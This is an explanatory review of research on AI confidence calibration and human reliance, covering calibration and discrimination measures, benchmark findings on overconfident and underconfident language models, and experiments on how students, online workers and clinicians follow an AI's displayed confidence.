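# How people rely on an AI's displayed confidence when that confidence is miscalibrated

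## What is miscalibrated confidence, and how is reliance on it measured?

Displayed confidence is any signal shown with an AI's answer that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. It can be a number ("87%"), a label ("high") or a phrase ("I'm certain", "I'm not sure, but"). Image classifiers and many other statistical models compute such numbers as a by-product of reaching an answer. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write one as text when asked. Someone who asks an AI about a rash or a clause in a contract usually can't check the answer, and knowing the system's overall accuracy doesn't help much with a particular case. They can use the displayed confidence to decide whether to act on the answer (at 98%, for example) or get a second opinion (at 55%).

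Displayed confidence is useful only if it is roughly accurate. An AI's confidence is calibrated when it matches the AI's accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. An overconfident AI shows more confidence than its accuracy warrants, and an underconfident one shows less. Both are miscalibrated. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on how people respond to miscalibrated confidence, especially whether they follow it and how long they take to stop. The results are hard to interpret without checking how each paper defines its measures, because different papers use different names for the same quantity and, worse, the same name for different quantities.

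### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure of miscalibration is the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 language models, uses it because its sign shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. However, errors in opposite directions cancel out. If an AI shows 90% confidence on half its answers and 50% on the other half, and gets 70% right in each half, the signed gap is zero even though every displayed confidence is off by 20 percentage points.

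Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancellation. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy inside each bin, drop the sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ the average confidence in that bin and $\bar{y}_b$ the share of its answers that were right. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

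One example of miscalibrated confidence comes from AI mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and to give a probability for each before trying. The model resolved nine of the 87 problems that remained after an audit.

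| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share resolved | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 42/87 × 47.7 = 23.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 19/87 × 56.8 = 12.4 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 17/87 × 54.8 = 10.7 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 8/87 × 45.0 = 4.1 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 1/87 × 90.0 = 1.0 |

The last column adds up to about 51 points, an ECE of 0.513. The signed gap is almost the same (an average forecast of 61.7% against 10.3% resolved) because the model was overconfident in every band, so no errors cancelled out. The gap is large partly because the model picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favors problems whose chances it overestimated over those it underestimated.

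ECE changes with the number of bins, a known weakness that ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge. Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The conjecture forecasts scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored.

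### Measuring discrimination

In that table, the success rate also climbs from about 5% in the lowest band to 38% in the fourth (the top band holds a single problem). The forecasts were very inaccurate as probabilities, but they still helped tell more promising problems from less promising ones. This ability is called discrimination, or metacognitive sensitivity in psychology. It is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is on average.

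The usual measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve" (some papers write AUROC). *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. For the conjectures, AUC was 0.714.

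Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. Suppose that three AIs each answer 100 questions, and that each gets 70 right.

| AI | Shown on the 70 right answers | Shown on the 30 wrong answers | Average shown | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% on all | 70% on all | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 90% on 54, 40% on 16 | 90% on 6, 40% on 24 | 70% | 0 | 0.79 |
| Always near the top | 100% on all | 99% on all | 99.7% | 0.30 | 1.00 |

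The constant AI is perfectly calibrated, but its display doesn't help a user decide which answers to accept. It shows 70% for right and wrong answers alike, so the user learns the AI's overall accuracy but nothing about the current question. The AI whose displayed confidence is always near the top of the scale is badly overconfident, yet a user who knew that 99% meant "wrong" could catch every error. This second case expands on an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026).

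The faults also differ in how hard they are to repair. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that a developer can often correct calibration afterward by rescaling the numbers, whereas better discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training. Rescaling would help the AI whose confidence stays near the top of the scale, but not the one whose confidence is constant, because it has only one number to rescale.

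Servajean and Servajean argue that AUC partly measures how good the AI is at the task itself, because an AI with more information about the answer also has more information for rating that answer. A model with a higher AUC than another may therefore just be better at answering the questions.

### The answer-advice-revise experiment

Reliance means acting on the AI's answer, so it describes the person, whereas calibration and discrimination describe the AI. Most experiments measure reliance in the same way. A participant answers a problem alone, sometimes also rating their own confidence, and then sees the AI's answer and its confidence. The participant can then keep or change their answer, and this final answer is the one that counts. Some studies then give outcome feedback, which means showing the correct answer, while others move on to the next problem without revealing how the AI did.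 After many such trials, the researcher compares people who saw different confidence displays.

Researchers can detect reliance by recording a participant's answer before showing them the AI's. If the participant first chooses B, sees that the AI chose A, and switches to A, the advice probably changed their answer. If they chose A from the start, a final answer of A is very little evidence that they relied on the AI.

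The AI in these studies is usually a script whose answers and confidence the experimenter sets in advance. The experimenter can then give two groups identical advice and change only the displayed confidence, so that any difference in behaviour is due to that change. The tasks tend to be artificial too. Li and Steyvers had 110 online participants watch three-second animations of coloured dots and judge which colour was most frequent, with help from an AI whose accuracy and discrimination varied between participants. No participant has expert knowledge of this task, so expertise doesn't distort the comparison, but the task is very different from making a diagnosis.

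Participants in this design answer first, whereas many people consult a chatbot before they have formed a view. Someone who has just committed to an answer may be harder to persuade. If so, rates from this design understate reliance in ordinary use.

### Counting overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), which compared well-calibrated, overconfident and underconfident AIs, calls them misuse and disuse. When a paper reports either one as a percentage, the result depends on which cases are counted in the denominator.

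Suppose a participant answers 100 two-option problems alone and gets 70 right. The AI also gets 70 right. They agree on 60 problems (50 right, 10 wrong) and disagree on 40, of which the AI gets 20 right. After seeing the AI's answers, the participant switches to a wrong one 8 times and rejects a right one 12 times.

| Denominator | Overreliance (8 cases) | Underreliance (12 cases) |
|---|---|---|
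| All 100 trials | 8% | 12% |
| The 40 disagreements | 20% | 30% |
| Only the 20 disagreements where the AI was wrong (overreliance) or right (underreliance) | 40% | 60% |

Every row describes the same behaviour, so one paper might report overreliance of 8% and another 40% for participants who acted identically. A researcher could also count every final answer that matches a wrong AI answer. This fourth measure gives 18 out of 30, or 60%, although the participant had already chosen 10 of those 18 answers before seeing any advice.

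Disagreement rates are better for comparing how easily confidence displays sway people, while all-trials rates are better for measuring the total harm. People can switch only when they disagree with the AI, so the all-trials rate depends on how often they disagree. If the same participant had 20 disagreements instead of 40, in the same proportions, all-trials overreliance would halve to 4% even though they were just as ready to switch. Final accuracy alone can fail to show any of this. This participant lost 8 correct answers by taking bad advice and gained 8 by taking good advice, so they finished with 70 out of 100, the same score they started with.

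### What a wrong number costs

Li and Steyvers treat the decision as a choice between one's own answer and the AI's, where the best policy is to choose whichever is more likely to be right. A miscalibrated display does harm by leading people to misjudge which answer that is.

Suppose a user is 75% likely to be right on some type of case. The AI shows 80% confidence on these cases but is right on only 70% of them. If the user believes the displayed number, they will follow the AI every time, because 80% is higher than 75%, and be right 70% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time without the AI, so the inflated confidence lowers their accuracy on these cases by five percentage points.

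Those five points are an average over all such cases, including those where the user and the AI give the same answer and it makes no difference whose is used. With two answer options and independent errors, the user and the AI disagree in 40% of cases. In those cases, the user is right about 56% of the time and the AI about 44%, so the loss is 12.5 points.

When an AI is right 70% of the time but shows 80% confidence, the inflated figure changes the choice only for users whose own chance of being right is between 70% and 80%. Following the AI lowers that chance by up to ten percentage points. Someone with a 60% chance should follow the AI whether it shows 70% or 80%, and someone with an 85% chance should keep their own answer either way. An underconfident AI can instead lead users to reject advice they should follow. If it shows 70% but is right 80% of the time, a user with a 75% chance keeps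 their own answer, although following the AI would raise their chance of being right by five points.

This arithmetic assumes that users know their own chance of being right, that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and, most importantly, that users take the displayed confidence literally. A user who knew that this AI is right 70% of the time when it displays 80% would lose nothing from the miscalibration.

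### How miscalibrated are current models?

All of this matters because developers have not solved calibration, although AI systems are less uniformly overconfident than people often claim.

How often a model is overconfident depends heavily on the form in which it expresses its confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, August 2026) gave short puzzles to Qwen3-4B, an open model. In one example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue box. The evidence supports only "it might be". Across 300 uncertain cases, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% when it answered in ordinary words, in 27% when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if the answer was undetermined, and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5, even though any score below 5 counted as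 uncertain. However, Qwen3-4B is tiny by current standards and ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Mazzaccara and colleagues cite evidence that both size and reasoning reduce overconfidence.

Larger models are often still poorly calibrated. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (*Jev in Medicine*, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 1,373 medical examination questions. With reasoning on, its average confidence was 97.3% and its accuracy was 82.7%. It gave a confidence of 90% or more on 180 of its 237 errors. Its confidence did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.80), but nearly all of that information lay in differences within a narrow band at the top of the scale, which a reader is unlikely to notice. Across four medical benchmarks, the model's overconfidence ranged from 8.4 to 16.0 points.

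Other tests from October 2026 also found overconfidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that mix text and images. All eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy, at 10.1 points, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models spot false or unsupported content in other models' answers. It found that GPT-6 models were more overconfident than cheaper systems built to return a probability for each permitted answer.

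Discrimination can also fail. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that, in a task about the age of a text's author, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only +0.12 for Claude Fable 5, indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was therefore slightly more confident, on average, when it was wrong.

The same model can be overconfident on one task and well calibrated on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol 41 distinct questions about a folder of financial documents. All 123 of its answers came with a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.5, but only 82.9% were graded correct. Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had failed some correct answers, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller. *Frontier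 vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a gap of only 0.1 points for the same model when it distinguished AI-generated portraits from real ones, and found Claude Fable 5 underconfident by 5.7 points. Someone who had learned from the portraits to take GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence literally would have trusted its answers about the financial documents too much.

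Claude Opus 4.6 was also underconfident in all four categories of ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 questions. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, about twice that of someone who guesses among the four options and states 25% confidence every time.

Some apparent underconfidence is an artefact of which questions the researchers count. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models which company's AI had written a text. On 973 texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 gave 573 answers with a confidence between 40% and 50%, and all 573 were right. The model looks extremely underconfident here because these texts came from the three companies it identifies best, and it had no information about that restriction. Across texts from all 11 companies in the study,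 it named the right company 59.9% of the time, and its "Anthropic" answers were right only about half the time, so a confidence between 40% and 50% was fairly close to the right level for those answers.

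## Do people follow the confidence an AI displays?

A miscalibrated confidence score can mislead only people who act on it. In most experiments, people respond to the confidence an AI displays, but how strongly depends on what else they know about the AI, and seeing the score doesn't reliably make their final answers more accurate. Psychologists studied the same problem in human advisers before most of the AI research was done, and their experiments still show clearly when confidence persuades people.

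### Confident human advisers

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to a Wake Forest University press release (2001) about the work, which it describes as using 24 fictional stocks, two thirds of the students would rather have hired that adviser.

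Price and Stone attribute this to a "confidence heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is more often right. A forecast counts as right here if it falls on the correct side of 50%, so when a stock rises, forecasts of 60% and 95% are equally right. Yet in the third experiment, an adviser's confidence affected both the students' preference and how many right forecasts they thought the adviser had made.

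However, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people inclined to reflective thinking rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappears when the situation is fairly certain.

The shortcut works as long as confident people are right more often. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, invented advisers whose confidence and accuracy varied independently. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, read an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. Confident advisers claimed 95% confidence on average, and unconfident ones 30%. On the first five photographs, accurate advisers were always right and inaccurate ones always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each photograph.

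Given that feedback, participants did not reward confidence for its own sake. They rated accurate advisers as slightly more credible if they were confident (4.00 against 3.67), but inaccurate advisers as less credible if they were confident (2.23 against 2.84). Sah and colleagues also measured how far people moved toward the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

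Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has a weight of advice of 15/20, or 0.75. The average was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. The figure for inaccurate advisers probably overstates their influence, because the formula treats movement away from the advice the same as movement toward it.

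The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some got this feedback for free, some got none, and some could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket. A perfect estimate earned two tickets.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Weight of advice, confident adviser | Weight of advice, unconfident adviser |
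|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (not a significant difference) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When participants received no feedback, they relied on the adviser's confidence, which was all they had to go on. Advisers who were always wrong persuaded them about as much as advisers who were always right (0.79 and 0.77).

When Sah and colleagues offered feedback for sale, participants bought it at only about 22% of opportunities. They bought it an average of 0.63 times when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was not. The study assigned advisers at random, so the confidence must have caused this difference. This is more worrying than the persuasion itself, because a confident adviser who is wrong also discourages people from buying the feedback that would expose the error. Among people who bought feedback, confident and unconfident advisers were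 equally persuasive, but that comparison is weaker evidence because buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

### What changes when people can see an AI's confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared people who saw an AI's confidence with people who did not. In the study, 72 online workers used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice records, each worker made 40 predictions, answering alone before seeing anything from the AI and learning the correct answer after each one. Half the workers saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The AI was a real model, and its confidence was well calibrated. The researchers drew equal numbers of records from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so workers saw many more low-confidence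 cases than they would have in a random sample.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, workers who couldn't see the AI's confidence chose its prediction about equally often in every confidence band. Those who could see it chose the AI's prediction more often overall, and nearly all of the increase came from cases where the confidence was above 80%. The researchers also hid the AI's prediction from half the workers, who had to decide whether to hand over a case without knowing the AI's answer. These workers were also more likely to hand over a case when the confidence was high.

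Workers' final accuracy, however, was no better when they could see the AI's confidence. Workers averaged 65% on their own and the AI averaged 75%, and the AI was more accurate in every confidence band. On average, the best policy was therefore to follow the AI every time, so showing its confidence could help only by persuading workers to follow the AI when they otherwise would not have. There were few such cases at high confidence, because cases that were easy for the AI were usually easy for people too.

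By a rough calculation, showing the AI's confidence could have improved accuracy only slightly. If a worker gets 85% of the eight records in the top band right, the AI gets 95% right, and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 1.5 of the eight. If seeing the confidence raises the worker's rate of switching in those disagreements by 20 percentage points, the worker makes 0.3 extra switches and gets about 0.16 more answers right, which adds 0.4 percentage points to accuracy over the 40 records. An experiment with 72 people could not detect an improvement that small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a confidence display would help more if people and the AI tended to err on different cases. They had tried to give some workers an advantage by leaving marital status, the most informative attribute, out of the AI's data and telling the workers so, but this did not change the results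 significantly.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, ran a much larger experiment and found a weaker response. They asked 1,224 online workers to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each worker had help from an AI that always showed either low confidence (50% to 80%) or high confidence (80% to 100%). The researchers told some workers that the AI had been 60% accurate on earlier data, and others that it had been 90% accurate. Workers got no feedback on individual predictions, but after the first 20, some learned that the AI had got 55% of them right and others that it had got 95% right. All the workers then made 20 more predictions.

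High confidence clearly raised people's belief that the AI was right. Among workers whose AI was right 55% of the time, those who saw high confidence rated identical predictions as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right. The evidence that they also followed the AI more was much weaker. Rechkemmer and Yin report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For these workers, high confidence had an effect of 0.72 on belief but only 0.15 on switching to the AI's answer (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.31). After people saw the AI's score on the first 20 predictions, high confidence still raised belief (0.56) but had no detectable effect on switching. The score itself had an effect of 0.75.

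Rechkemmer and Yin conclude that accuracy affects what people do more than confidence does. Their evidence supports this well for the accuracy workers observed, but much less well for the accuracy they only read about at the start, which had an effect on switching of 0.17, compared with 0.15 for confidence. In their supplementary analysis, the p-values for the two effects are 0.03 and 0.08. These fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but that doesn't show that the effects differ.

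The results probably differ from those of Zhang and colleagues partly because the experiments were designed differently. Zhang's workers saw confidence vary between records, so they could follow the AI at 95% and refuse at 55%. In the speed-dating experiment, each worker saw only high numbers or only low ones. A worker who sees 80% or more every time learns little about which predictions to doubt, and might reasonably ignore the numbers. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may take an accuracy figure as a fact and a confidence score as an estimate, and so ignore the score when they have both. They also suggest that people may switch to the AI's answer only when their belief in it passes some threshold, so a rise of seven points would change the decision only for people who were already close to that threshold.

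Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, looked at whether the value of a confidence display depends on how good the AI is. They had 135 online workers sort 192 blurred and distorted images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven", first alone and then with help from one of three image classifiers. Some workers saw only the AI's top answer. Others saw all 16 categories shaded in green, with darker shades for higher confidence. Everyone got outcome feedback after each image. The results give the change in odds when the confidence was visible:

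| The AI's accuracy compared with people's | Odds of changing one's answer | Odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Well below | +56% | −23% |
| About the same | +41% | No significant change |
| Above | −30% | +14% |

At these odds, someone who would otherwise get 80% of the images right would get about 75.5% right with the weakest AI and 82% with the strongest. Someone who would otherwise change 30% of their answers would change about 40% with the weakest AI and 23% with the strongest.

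People with the strongest AI changed fewer answers and got more right when they could see its confidence. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think that, without seeing it, these people followed a general rule of trusting a good AI, even for images they had recognized themselves. Seeing low confidence let them keep their own answer in those cases. The weakest AI was also the worst calibrated, so its displayed confidence may have misled people into accepting its mistakes. The experiment can't show whether it did, because the AIs' accuracy and calibration varied together.

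There are other reasons for caution about the numbers. The shaded display showed the AI's second and third choices as well as its confidence, so some workers may have changed their answers because they saw a plausible alternative. Each of the six groups had only 20 to 24 people. The paper describes regressions that adjust for how distorted the image was, but it mentions no adjustment for differences between individuals. If the analysis treated each person's 192 answers as independent, the effects are measured less precisely than the paper reports.

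The three experiments show that people can respond to a confidence display without benefiting from it, although a display is commonly assumed to work if people respond to it. Workers in the income experiment responded sensibly to well-calibrated confidence but got no benefit, and those with the weakest image classifier responded strongly and did worse. A study that reports only how often people switched, or how much they said they trusted the AI, therefore does not show whether displaying confidence helped.

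### Weighing the AI's confidence against one's own

Reliance also depends on how sure people are of their own answers. If people choose whichever answer, theirs or the AI's, seems more likely to be right, as in Li and Steyvers's best policy, the same displayed confidence should lead to different choices by different people, and by the same person in different cases.

People do seem to make some comparison of this kind. In the image experiment, the more confident workers had been in an answer, the less likely they were to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the same tendency when an AI's answer conflicted with the participant's own. Each additional point of initial confidence on the rating scale lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%.

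People can still make bad decisions when they compare the AI's confidence with their own. Participants in the 2026 study knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time on earlier questions, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI did about as well on these questions, they would have scored far higher by accepting all its answers. When people overestimate their own accuracy, comparing it with the AI's displayed confidence won't produce good decisions, even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated.

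Seeing an AI's confidence also shifts people's confidence in their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people in the United States to make the same kind of income predictions that Zhang and colleagues used. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 alone again, and rated their confidence in their own answer each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and showed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated overall. Half the participants got outcome feedback after every prediction, and the rest got none.

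Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's 80.4%. The gap shrank once people started working with the AI (*d* = −0.42 compared with the first stage). It widened a little after the AI was removed but stayed smaller than in the first stage (*d* = −0.30). Participants' confidence had moved closer to the AI's, but their accuracy, which averaged about 64% without help, did not change across the stages.

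Feedback weakened the shift. Without it, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations while the AI was present and was still 0.41 smaller afterward. With feedback, the gap shrank by 0.32, and by the last stage it no longer differed significantly from where it had started. Li and colleagues suggest that people's confidence moved back toward their actual accuracy because they could see their own results.

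Li and colleagues found no significant difference in the shift between groups in which the AI had different roles, which suggests that merely seeing an AI's confidence may be enough to change one's own. In some groups, the AI advised the participant, who made the final decision. In others, the final decision went to whichever of the two was more confident, or the AI decided and the participant only watched.

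For most participants the change was in the wrong direction, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident in the middle stage but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence took them further from their own accuracy. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time but feels 74% sure should switch when a calibrated AI shows 76% confidence in a different answer, and will do so if they compare the two numbers. But if weeks of seeing an AI show around 80% confidence have raised their own to 78%, the same comparison will lead them to keep the answer that is less likely to be right.

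The results from participants who used the AI as an adviser fit this account. Those whose self-confidence was worse calibrated rejected right advice more often (a correlation of 0.34), accepted wrong advice somewhat less often (−0.23), and gave less accurate final answers (−0.22). High displayed confidence may thus make people more willing to follow the AI on the current case but gradually harder to persuade on later ones. These correlations don't establish that the AI's confidence caused the pattern of reliance, because people who were overconfident before they used the AI would produce much the same results.

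A larger limitation is that every participant saw the same AI with the same average confidence, and no group went through the three stages without an AI. Li and colleagues argue that having an AI's help didn't simply boost people's confidence, because some who began above 80.4% came down. But people with unusually high ratings often give lower ones when asked again, whatever happens in between. The stronger evidence is that the average gap between people's confidence and the AI's closed. A second group whose AI showed, for example, 65% confidence would have made the case much stronger.

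### Do professionals respond in the same way?

The participants in all these experiments were students or members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks with little at stake. Professionals have years of training and often have information about a case that the AI lacks, so they might respond to its confidence differently.

Few studies have directly tested whether people follow the confidence an AI displays. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that each included at least 30 health professionals, and only two tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was. Only three of the 45 used language models, so most of what researchers know about clinicians and AI comes from tools that classify images, not from chatbots that can discuss a case.

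Clinicians resemble the online workers in some respects. Two studies in the review found that clinicians who were less sure of their first decision were more likely to switch to a conflicting recommendation. Of ten studies that examined how clinicians used an AI's recommendations, five found that experts followed them less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice in particular. A general reluctance to follow AI would have the same effect, but it would also lead experts to reject correct advice.

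Radiologists provide the clearest case of professionals underusing an AI's predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, last revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions as probabilities. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, whereas background information about the patient did. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement.

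Radiologists made two errors. They underweighted the AI's prediction, changing their assessment less than it justified, and they treated the prediction as statistically independent of their own information. For example, a disease might have a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a radiologist and an AI might each then put the chance at 70%. If their judgements were independent, the combined odds would be 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. But both studied the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already counted much of the AI's evidence, and the right answer is probably closer to 70%. Radiologists can therefore underweight the AI's prediction in general and still become too sure when it agrees with them.

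Calibrating the AI's numbers better would correct neither error, because both come from how radiologists use them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist decide with the AI's help. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since said in a press release from the North American radiology society RSNA (2025), "We're stuck between distrust and dependence." He and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue in the society's journal *Radiology* for clearly separating the roles of radiologist and AI.

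Other clinical studies are more favourable to showing confidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of the 53 that dealt with explanations or communicating uncertainty, 38 reported that features such as heatmaps, similar past cases or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnosis. In 22, the format affected the outcome, and some formats added to clinicians' mental workload or led them to over-rely on the AI because they inferred more certainty than its output warranted. The counts combine confidence scores with very different features, so it isn't possible to tell from them how much the scores contributed.

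Jackson and colleagues found two studies on AI certainty. In one, when the AI showed low certainty, experts benefited from an explanation of its recommendation but non-experts did not. In the other, showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI was highly certain. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have deferred too readily in those cases, which is the opposite of the radiologists' underweighting. None of the 45 studies gave clinicians feedback on their performance, so they had little chance to find out when a confident adviser was wrong, like the people who received advice on strangers' weights without learning the answers.

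## Does overstated confidence lead people to accept more wrong answers?

In the experiments that test this most directly, overstated confidence does lead people to accept more wrong answers. The size of the effect varies a great deal, however, and a large 2026 study of employees found no clear effect. A direct test has to hold the AI's accuracy fixed and change only its confidence. The experiment with three image classifiers was not a direct test because accuracy and calibration varied together.

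### An AI that is ten points too confident

The clearest test is a study, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, that compared well-calibrated, overconfident and underconfident AIs. It uses "misuse" for overreliance and "disuse" for underreliance. The researchers recruited 126 people through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and asked them whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got about 65% right. For each photograph, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. They practised on ten photographs, took a short survey, and then judged the 30 that counted. They were never told which answers were correct.

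The AI was right on 70% of the photographs for all three groups of 42 people. The groups differed only in the AI's average confidence, which was 60%, 70% or 80%. Individual confidence scores were up to 15 points above or below the average. A ten-point error is realistic, since GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by a similar amount on medical questions.

| | Underconfident AI (60%) | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
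|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption (switching to the AI's answer) | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Misuse | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Disuse | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy gained with the AI's help (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

Overconfidence increased misuse (accepting wrong advice) but not disuse (rejecting correct advice), while underconfidence increased disuse but not misuse (p < 0.001 for both increases). Both miscalibrated AIs helped people significantly less than the calibrated one did.

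The two rates are harder to interpret than they look. The researchers define misuse as the percentage of tasks on which a participant switched to a wrong AI answer, and disuse as the percentage on which a participant did not switch to a right one. But neither can be a percentage of all 30 photographs. The AI was wrong on only nine of them, so if misuse were measured that way, no participant's rate could exceed 30%, yet one group averaged 41%.

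Disuse is measured as a percentage of all decisions about the 21 photographs that the AI got right. The 42 people in each group made 882 such decisions, and the calibrated group's unrounded rate of 73.016% is exactly 644 of them. The count therefore includes cases where people had already chosen the right answer and had nothing to switch, which is why disuse is above 70% even with a calibrated AI and why most of that 73% is not underreliance in the usual sense.

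The same check fails for misuse. If misuse were a percentage of the nine photographs the AI got wrong, the calibrated group's 28.207% would be 106.6 decisions out of 378, which isn't a whole number. The figures fit better if misuse is the share of each participant's switches that went to a wrong answer. In that case, 41% means that about four in ten switches were mistakes, not that people accepted 41% of the AI's wrong answers.

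The other two measures give a more direct count. In the calibrated group, participants switched to the AI's right answer in 238 decisions (882 − 644). The group's accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points over 1,260 decisions, a net gain of 150 right answers. If participants changed their answers only to match the AI, they must have replaced 88 right answers with wrong ones (238 − 150).

| Decisions per group (out of 1,260) | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
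|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 147 | 238 | 236 |
| Right answers lost | 65 | 88 | 145 |
| Net gain | 82 | 150 | 91 |

People gave up about 65% more right answers with the overconfident AI than with the calibrated one, and they corrected no more wrong ones. If participants' first answers were right 65% of the time regardless of whether the AI was right, each group received wrong advice after about 246 right answers. People would then have given up roughly 36% of those answers with the calibrated AI and 59% with the overconfident one.

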